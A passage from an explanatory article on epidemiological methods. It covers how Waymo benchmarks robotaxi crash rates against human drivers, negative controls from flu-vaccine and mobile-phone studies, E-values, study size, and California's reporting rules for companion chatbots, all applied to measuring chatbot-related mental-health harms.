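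Crash rates also vary within a county, and taxis spend more time in busy districts. In an invented example, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, the county average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 70% of its driving there should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the robotaxi's rate is 4, that is 43% higher than the county average but 17% lower than the rate for people driving in the same districts. Waymo makes this correction by dividing the map into small cells and weighting each cell's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there, much as epidemiologists standardise an expected count by age. Quartz (2026) said the comparison was with people driving identical routes, which overstates how close the match is. The human mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmark can't be adjusted for time of day, although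 crash rates are higher late at night.

The comparison must also use the same outcome for driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo uses crashes that involved any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. These outcomes depend less on individual judgement than dents do, and the company must report all of them. Changes in reporting rules also affect them less. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), a new version of the federal order took effect in June 2025. It raised the damage threshold for reports, so a fall in reported minor crashes after that date could be due only to the new threshold.

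To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was legally parked. This is reasonable up to a point, but it means Waymo would not count a crash in which a stopped robotaxi made two other cars swerve into each other.

### Crashes that people never report

Waymo has to report every injury crash, while human drivers often don't tell the police about theirs. The regulator NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore divides the human benchmark rate by 0.68, the share that is reported, which raises it by 47%. The case reports about the RotaShield vaccine needed the same correction. The last column of the table shows the comparison without Waymo's correction, using the rates Waymo publishes for its first 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026.

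| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |

In November 2026, news outlets repeated the 82% figure from the first row. Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, and the benchmark predicts 1,023. By NHTSA's estimate, nobody would have reported about 327 of the predicted crashes to the police. Without them, Waymo's rate is still about a quarter of the human rate. In Los Angeles, though, leaving them out shrinks the reduction in injury crashes from two-thirds to half.

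Leaving out the correction would be unfair to Waymo, whose own count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. The uncertainty is much greater for crashes that only damage property. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would multiply the police-reported rate by 2.5 and 3.3 respectively. This discrepancy is a good reason to concentrate on injuries.

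The airbag results offer a check, because Waymo doesn't correct them for under-reporting. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common, at 0.29 per million miles for Waymo against 1.61 for the human benchmark. The reduction is 95% when counting only airbags in the Waymo or the benchmark driver's own vehicle. The two figures differ partly because a car that runs into the back of a robotaxi may set off its own airbags but not the robotaxi's.

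The choice of area can matter even more than the correction. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71. Removing the under-reporting correction lowers Waymo's estimate to about 4.6, still more than three times theirs. Their area included Oakland and other surrounding places, and they didn't weight it by where the taxis drive. The two estimates also cover different years, and Teoh and colleagues noticed sudden jumps in the official mileage figures that may be errors.

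San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of its predicted injury crashes, so a benchmark that is too high there would exaggerate the overall reduction. Replacing the benchmark of 6.71 with 1.27 in that city alone would lower the overall reduction from 82% to 68%. That substitution probably overcorrects, since the wider region has many roads that are quieter than the ones Waymo uses.

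### An analysis from outside the company

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the driverless side instead of adding estimated crashes to the human side. They read companies' descriptions of 977 incidents, discarded about a quarter (because, for example, a human was driving), and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the rest to the police. In making that judgment, they imagined a car without expensive sensors or a company's name on its doors. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

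| Waymo crashes counted, 2021–2024 | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Crashes a person would, or might, have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only crashes a person would clearly have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The middle row of the table shows the researchers' result, a rate ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The interval accounts only for chance uncertainty, and the table shows that judgement matters more. The coders knew they were reading about driverless cars, and the companies had written the descriptions and blacked out parts of them.

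As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs that the police had been involved. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the others, and took this as a sign that their method was conservative. But the last group contained 577 crashes, so 16% of it is about 92. In total, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Police may attend a crash without filing a report, and a stranded robotaxi probably attracts more attention than an ordinary car. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in proportion, the reduction would be 64% instead of 68%.

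Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, where the benchmark covered the wider region. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The pooled human rate could have been misleading because it is weighted by human mileage, which is distributed differently across the cities from Waymo's. If Waymo had crashed at the human rate in each city, it would have had about 192 crashes. It had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the pooling made almost no difference.

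The IIHS study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, and Waymo found 82%. The study compared a Waymo rate of 0.28 with a human benchmark of 1.49, while Waymo compared 0.67 with 3.77. Waymo counted more of its own minor injuries and used a higher human benchmark. Those two choices roughly cancel out, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. It is still reassuring that two defensible methods with different weaknesses both show a large reduction.

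### Other drivers as the benchmark

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, which is right for estimating how road safety would change if robotaxis replaced the average driver. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an Uber needs a comparison with Uber drivers, and someone asking how well a machine ought to drive may want a comparison with an alert, sober person.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Test cars with a human safety driver had a crash rate similar to that of the ride-hail drivers. Cruise, which has since closed its service, had a higher crash rate for its driverless cars than Waymo did. The rates ranged from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, many times the rates in police records, presumably because companies log minor bumps that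 drivers would otherwise not report. Ride-hail drivers are close to an active comparator because they do the same job on the same streets, and their employers' records may capture minor crashes better than police records do. But the data included only about a million driverless miles by Waymo, and Waymo says no public source gives ride-hail crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

Nobody has a good crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. How much such a rate would differ from the overall human rate depends on the severity of the crashes counted. If drunk drivers cover 2% of miles and have 10% of injury crashes (both figures invented), excluding them lowers the human injury-crash rate by only 8%. If they have 30% of fatal crashes, excluding them lowers the fatal-crash rate by 29%. Waymo has instead used simulation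 to compare its software with a model of an alert driver. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its simulated software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results of such simulations depend on how the simulated people behave.

New cars are easier to study. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims from 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers.

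| Waymo's reduction in claims | Against all human-driven cars | Against cars from model years 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

The newer human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, so better brakes, airbags and driver assistance can explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Counting insurance claims also avoids relying on police reports, although people may be quicker to claim against a large company than against an individual driver.

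### What remains disputed

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies behind the company's figures. Anyone can download the data and match each crash to a federal report, which partly addresses the concern about bias. Two of the three IIHS researchers had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, which is a minor connection. Their use of Waymo's mileage data limits their independence more, but the company would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to erase the 82% reduction.

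Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash for every 45 million miles on surface streets. At that rate, about six would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two (an invented count), the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate would be 0.33, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.2. Even the estimated 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths combined is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The count of 3 could rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. Three more cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

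A crash is less likely to injure someone when the robotaxi is between fares, because nobody is inside it. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, the study's 81% reduction would have been about 74%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by just as much.

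A lower rate per mile also does not guarantee fewer injuries overall, because robotaxis may add traffic. The effect depends on what passengers would otherwise have done, so Waymo uses the wrong calculation when it argues on its page that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. A robotaxi mile has 18% of the injury risk of a human-driven mile. Replacing a human-driven mile therefore cuts the risk by 82%, while replacing a walk or a train journey adds most or all of that 18%. Ignoring the risks of walking and trains, injuries would rise if fewer than 18% of robotaxi miles replaced human driving, which seems unlikely for a taxi service.

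Waymo counts every crash, whoever was to blame. In the IIHS study, its cars were possibly or probably the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Counting only those would make Waymo look better, but it could miss harm the cars help cause, because a car that brakes without warning may be hit from behind and bear no legal blame. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% estimate is based on 13 crashes and is compatible with no difference.

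Rear-end crashes also show how a crash mix can mislead. Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes was 48% lower than its benchmark predicts, but they made up 48% of its cars' injury crashes, compared with 17% in the benchmark. Their share was larger because the rate of intersection crashes was 96% lower. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that robotaxis have a rear-end problem. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crash types across all the companies that file federal reports, without needing their mileage, and acknowledges that it can't measure rates. It has the same strengths and weaknesses as disproportionality analysis of drug reports.

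Freeways will require a new benchmark because they usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, though at higher speeds. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles on streets and 1 on freeways, and a robotaxi that drives exactly as well as they do moves a quarter of its miles to freeways. Its rate will fall to 3.25, and anyone who still uses the street benchmark will report a 19% improvement. Waymo's record on streets also doesn't show how safely its cars will drive at 65 miles an hour. The company plans to report the two road types separately once it has enough freeway miles, which would avoid the mistake that inflated Autopilot's figures.

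### Why chatbots are harder to judge

Harm rates are easier to compare for driverless cars than for chatbots. A robotaxi's odometer records the exact mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. A crash has a time, a place and usually a witness, and federal rules require the company to report it whether or not anyone blames the software. A psychotic episode may develop over weeks, and the chatbot's maker may never hear of it. Reverse causation, a central problem with chatbots, is a minor concern for cars because an impending crash doesn't lead people to take a robotaxi. Police and highway agencies were also recording human drivers' crashes and mileage, by place and type of road, long before the first robotaxi. To build a comparable record, a chatbot study would have to follow matched users from the day they signed up.

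According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Its competitor Zoox had ten crashes in the study that a person would or might have reported to the police, but the researchers could not calculate Zoox's crash rate without its mileage.

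## Testing the comparison and reporting the result

Chatbot researchers have no benchmark as good as the one for driverless cars, so they need to check how biased a comparison is before trusting its result. They can test it with a negative control, which is an outcome that the product cannot have affected or an exposure that cannot have caused the harm. If the comparison still shows a difference, that difference must come from bias or chance.

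### Deaths before the flu season

For years, studies found that older people who had a flu vaccine were much less likely to die in winter than those who did not. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested this over eight years with 72,527 people aged 65 and over in Washington State, comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people before, during and after the flu season.

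| Vaccinated people's risk relative to unvaccinated people's | Before the season | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

A vaccine can't prevent flu deaths before the flu arrives, so the 61% lower death rate before the season must reflect who gets vaccinated. Someone dying of cancer in October is unlikely to go out for a flu shot. Many of these people die within months, which would explain why the gap shrank. The researchers concluded that the bias before the season was large enough to account for the vaccine's entire apparent benefit during the season.

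The bias was already fading when the ratio of 0.56 was observed, so they could not remove it by dividing by 0.39. Doing so gives 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised deaths by 44%. The midpoint between 0.39 and 0.74 on a ratio scale is 0.54, close to the observed 0.56, so the bias could account for nearly all of the observed difference. The vaccine may still have worked. If flu caused 5% of deaths during the season and the vaccine prevented half of them (both figures invented), the true ratio for all deaths would be about 0.98, and even a small bias would hide an effect of that size.

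Adjusting for people's recorded diagnoses moved every ratio further from 1. In *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, adjusting with propensity scores also made the vaccine look more effective among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba. One possible reason is that diagnosis codes are better at identifying people who visit a doctor than people who are too frail to leave home. Without data from the months before flu season, the researchers might have thought the adjusted results were more accurate.

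A more specific outcome also helps. In *Estimation of influenza vaccine effectiveness in elderly people*, Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021) counted laboratory-confirmed flu in Finland instead of deaths from any cause, and used negative controls to look for any remaining confounding.

### Negative controls for a chatbot study

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a good negative control. It must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome it is testing, and it must be subject to the same biases as the main comparison. Researchers often neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% gave a reason to expect the same biases.

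Several controls could work for a study of chatbots and psychosis.

| Negative control | Bias it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric admissions in the year before first use | Users were already less well | People in the worst crises may not sign up until later |
| Appendicitis | One group's illnesses reach the records more often | Unrelated to loneliness or poor sleep |
| Starting a late-night puzzle game | Sleepless people take up any new pastime | The game may itself cost people sleep |
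| Using a voice assistant | Users simply like new technology | Many people want one only for music or lights |

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* used a control like the last one, with 13,016 people who had posted in Reddit forums about Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant as one of its comparison groups. This control will stop working once voice assistants can hold long personal conversations. A chatbot may persuade someone to seek a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so that diagnosis may be a poor control even though the condition begins in childhood.

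Suppose a study finds a rate ratio of 1.5 for psychosis among new chatbot users compared with people who start using a meditation app. The ratio is 1.0 for appendicitis and 1.4 for psychiatric admissions in the year before people started using either product. The appendicitis result suggests that hospital records cover both groups equally well. The earlier admissions suggest that much of the excess risk was there before people started using the chatbot, as in the Swedish study of isotretinoin. But dividing 1.5 by 1.4 won't necessarily give the correct ratio, because a history of admissions may be linked to psychosis more or less strongly than to another admission.

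Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that these tests can miss confounding or falsely indicate it. Two opposite biases may cancel out, or a control may have too few cases to show anything. For this reason, Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result. They also note that negative controls are poor at detecting errors that pull a ratio towards 1, such as inaccurate records of who used the product. Positive controls, where the true effect is known, are better at detecting these errors. For example, people recently discharged from psychiatric hospital have a raised risk of self-harm, so a study that failed to find this would probably be missing cases.

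### Mobile phones and brain tumours

Researchers sometimes discover bias because a result is implausible. Interphone, a study in 13 countries that began in 2000, compared the past phone use of people with and without brain tumours. Most of its analyses counted someone as a regular user after at least one call a week for six months, according to *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer*. *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study* reports that regular users had an odds ratio of 0.81 for glioma, the main malignant type (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.94), and 0.79 for meningioma, which is usually benign. If phone use caused these differences, regular use would have reduced the odds of either tumour by about a fifth, which is implausible.

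Refusals explain part of this. *Mobile phone use and risk of acoustic neuroma* covers the North European part of Interphone, where 83–84% of people with the tumour took part, but only 51–61% of people without it did. People who refused the full interview but answered a short questionnaire were less likely to use a phone regularly than those who took part.

In an invented example, 60% of people use phones, whether or not they have a tumour.

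| Invented figures | Users invited | Users taking part | Non-users invited | Non-users taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a tumour | 600 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| People without one | 600 | 360 | 400 | 200 |

The odds ratio is (600 ÷ 400) ÷ (360 ÷ 200) = 0.83, even though phones have no effect. If phones raised the odds of a tumour by a fifth, the same refusals would give a ratio of exactly 1.

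In Interphone, refusals alone would have produced a ratio of between 0.87 and 0.92, so they probably don't account for the whole result. The apparent protection was also similar whether or not centres told people the study was about phones. But a later study, *A case–control study of risk of leukaemia*, found no such protection. The paper suggests two possible reasons. Its comparison group was made up of relatives by marriage and other non-blood relatives, 75% of whom took part, and its invitations described a study of leukaemia and modern life. People who avoid chatbots may be just as reluctant to join a study of AI and mental health, so researchers should describe its subject in similarly general terms.

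Interphone also found hints of a higher glioma risk among the heaviest users, but the researchers thought that bias and error ruled out a causal interpretation (Betts, 2010, *First Combined Analysis from INTERPHONE Inconclusive*). People with a tumour may overestimate how much they used their phones, which would raise the ratio, while refusals to take part lower it.

Danish researchers avoided interviews by taking 420,095 early subscribers from phone companies' records and looking them up in the national cancer register. Brain tumours were about as common among subscribers as in the rest of the population. Among people who had subscribed for at least ten years, they were only 0.66 times as common, which is again implausibly low.

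Business subscriptions did not identify the person using the phone, so those users, who were probably among the heaviest callers, stayed in the reference group. The country had about 200,000 such subscriptions and roughly 4 million adults. If phones doubled the risk and one in twenty of the reference group used one, the measured risk ratio would fall only from 2 to 2 ÷ 1.05, or 1.9. People who first subscribed after 1995 also counted as non-subscribers, which was a bigger problem. Once 80% of the reference group had phones, the ratio would fall to 2 ÷ 1.8, or 1.1. According to *Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence*, the study also did not measure how much each person used a phone.

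A study that looked up paying ChatGPT subscribers in a health register could repeat these mistakes. Many of the supposed non-users would have a free account, a work account or a different chatbot.

COSMOS, a study that recruited adults in six countries between 2007 and 2019, recorded phone use before anyone fell ill. This matters because people with tumours make different errors in reporting their phone use than people without them, as *Use of Mobile Phones and Radiofrequency-Emitting Devices in the COSMOS-France Cohort* explains. In 2024 the COSMOS researchers reported on 264,574 participants followed for a median of seven years. The hazard ratio for glioma was 1.00 for each additional 100 hours of calls (0.98 to 1.02). But only 149 participants had developed glioma, and the ratio for the 10% with the most hours of calls was 1.07 (0.62 to 1.86).

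The Million Women Study in the UK had many more cases, with 3,268 brain tumours among 776,156 women over 14 years. Women who had ever used a mobile phone had a relative risk of 0.97 for all brain tumours (0.90 to 1.04) and 0.89 for glioma (0.80 to 0.99). Chance or a small remaining bias seems to explain the glioma result better than a protective effect does. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies* calculates that if phones made tumours grow faster, the study could still have found a ratio of about 0.98. The study could therefore miss such an effect, but the calculation assumes the effect and isn't evidence for it. Together, these studies make a large effect of ordinary phone use unlikely, though they can't exclude a small one or one that takes decades to appear.

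### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Even if the negative controls look reassuring, researchers may have missed a confounder. The E-value shows how strong it would have to be to explain a result. For a rate ratio (RR) above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If the ratio is 1.3, a hidden confounder would have to be about 1.9 times as common among users (1.3 + √0.39) and also multiply the risk by about 1.9 to explain away the whole excess. If one link is weaker, the other must be stronger. For example, a confounder 1.5 times as common among users would have to multiply the risk by about 3.3.

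*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey that linked daily AI use to 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. This odds ratio of 1.3 exaggerates the risk ratio because depression is common. Taking the square root, a usual correction, gives a risk ratio of 1.14 and an E-value of only about 1.5. Loneliness could easily be that strongly linked to both daily use and depression.

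A high E-value doesn't prove that a result is free of confounding. For a ratio below 1, researchers first divide 1 by the ratio, so the flu vaccine's ratio of 0.56 during the season becomes 1.79 and has an E-value of 3.0. The ratio of 0.39 before the season has an even higher E-value of 4.6, but the vaccine caused none of that difference, so frailty is evidently a very strong confounder.

Researchers should also calculate the E-value for whichever end of the confidence interval is closer to 1. If the interval around an estimate of 1.3 began at 1.05, that E-value would be only 1.3. An E-value also doesn't account for refusals, misdiagnosis or early illness that leads people to use a chatbot.

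### How much data a study needs

Suppose a harm normally affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, and researchers know that rate exactly. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase at the usual 95% level, the number of cases they would need to expect among users if the product had no effect is roughly

[(1.96 + 0.84 × √RR) ÷ (RR − 1)]².

| Rate ratio to detect | Expected cases | Person-years of use | Person-years per group if researchers must also measure the comparison rate |
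|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 800 | 8 million | 16 million |
| 1.25 | 135 | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 1.5 | 36 | 360,000 | 800,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 100,000 | 250,000 |

Eight million person-years is less than 1% of a year's use by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, but no study of chatbots and health has been nearly that large.

A small study that finds no increase in harm rules out very little. If a study followed 10,000 users for a year, researchers might expect one case at the comparison population's rate. If one occurred, the ratio would be 1, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 5.6. The researchers could accurately report that they found no increase, but the chatbot could still have increased the risk fivefold.

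More data reduces the effects of chance but not bias. With 800 cases, chance variation is only about 7% either way, much less than the bias in the flu studies. A study of 8 million person-years with a poor comparison group could produce a narrow confidence interval around a wrong estimate.

### Reporting an excess and acting on it

Suppose a study follows new chatbot users and people who started a meditation app for a million person-years each, and records 130 hospital admissions for psychosis in the first group and 100 in the second (invented figures). A newspaper might write that chatbots raise the risk of psychosis by 30%. A fuller report would give 13 admissions per 100,000 person-years among chatbot users, 10 among meditation app users, and an excess of 3 (95% interval 0.03 to 6). If the excess were causal and applied to 100 million users, it would mean 3,000 extra admissions a year,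 with a 95% interval of 30 to 6,000.

The report should also state which denominator and which alternative the researchers used, whether the cases are diagnoses, admissions or flagged messages, and what the negative controls showed.

Studies should also count the harms a chatbot prevents, using the same groups and the same period. If the users above had 5 fewer admissions for self-harm per 100,000 person-years, reporting only the psychosis would be misleading. Subtracting one number from the other would also be misleading, because the two harms affect different people and may not be equally serious.

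Claims of benefit need the same scrutiny as claims of harm. *Enhanced Estimates of the Influenza Vaccination Effect in Preventing Mortality* reports 16% fewer deaths among vaccinated older people in Navarre, Spain, and estimates that one death was prevented for every 328 people vaccinated. The second figure expresses the benefit clearly, but even a fraction of the bias found in Washington could produce a 16% difference.

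Regulators can't always wait for an interval that excludes zero, and US health officials did not wait for conclusive evidence about RotaShield. Suppose officials believe there is a 20% chance that the excess of 3 per 100,000 is real. Among 100 million users, waiting two years for better evidence would lead to an expected 0.2 × 3,000 × 2 = 1,200 extra admissions. That would justify a minor, reversible measure, such as a default limit on long sessions, if it prevented a substantial share of those admissions. The same estimate might not justify a ban, which would also take the chatbot away from people it helps.

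California is taking precautions of this kind for children. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companion chatbots to limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and to turn off notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent will be able to change these defaults. Researchers could study the effect on self-harm by comparing the same age groups as for Character.AI's restriction, but because all the defaults change on the same date, the comparison could show only their combined effect. Researchers could have studied the measures separately if they had been introduced in stages.

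### What California will make companies publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. From 1 July 2027, companies must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online.

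Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, replaced SB 243's rules for children but left this reporting duty unchanged. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm, and it can make the safer company look worse.

| Invented figures | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share detected | 90% | 30% |
| Referrals per detected user | 3 | 1 |
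| Referrals reported | 27,000 | 3,000 |

Company A reports nine times as many referrals because it finds more of the people in trouble and reminds them more often. False alarms would increase its count further. A company could also report more referrals than last year because it gained users, lowered its detection threshold or made people more willing to confide.

Readers can't calculate a rate from the reports alone because SB 243 doesn't require companies to report their number of users. Under the law, a report "shall include only the information listed", so a company couldn't add that number, though it could publish it elsewhere. The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but not to disclose how often those methods fail. It also doesn't specify whether the count covers only users in California, which makes it hard to choose a denominator from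 public statistics.

Adam's Law will produce more information, but not harm rates. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Large companies that allow child users must also have an independent audit by January 2029, or before launching their first chatbot if that is later. They must post a high-level summary of the audit. Auditors will examine whether a company follows the law and how it tested its safeguards. The state attorney general may obtain a full report for cause but must keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

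By January 2028 the attorney general must also open a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. The complaints could reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for. But they will probably surge after a prominent lawsuit, as they did with Toyota, and the law does not require a matching count of users.

Two other provisions may be more useful to researchers. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those transcripts could help investigators understand individual cases, but investigators would also need transcripts from similar children who came to no harm to tell which features were unusual. Companies must also determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. According to Eichen and Leong, phones' operating systems and app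 stores will supply age brackets of under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. Companies that collect these could count the users in each bracket far more accurately than before.

Other states may go further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and has a separate column for those that require transparency reports. A useful reporting law would require at least the following.

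| Figure | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Number of different users referred each month | Counting people instead of repeated notices |
| Users and hours of use by age, sex and state | Calculating rates and standardising them |
| Error rates of the detection system for each model version | Correcting for missed cases and false alarms |
| Dates of changes to models, memory and detection | Separating a change in the product from a change in its users |
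| Hospital admissions and deaths among users, from linked records | Measuring harm instead of conversations |

Companies could publish most of the first four without revealing anyone's conversations. Researchers could then compare rates of detected distress between model versions, or between companies that define a crisis in the same way. To compare users' health with other people's, they would also need the linked records. They would have to get data on the comparison group's admissions and deaths from health agencies or insurers, because a chatbot company has no records of people who have never used its product.
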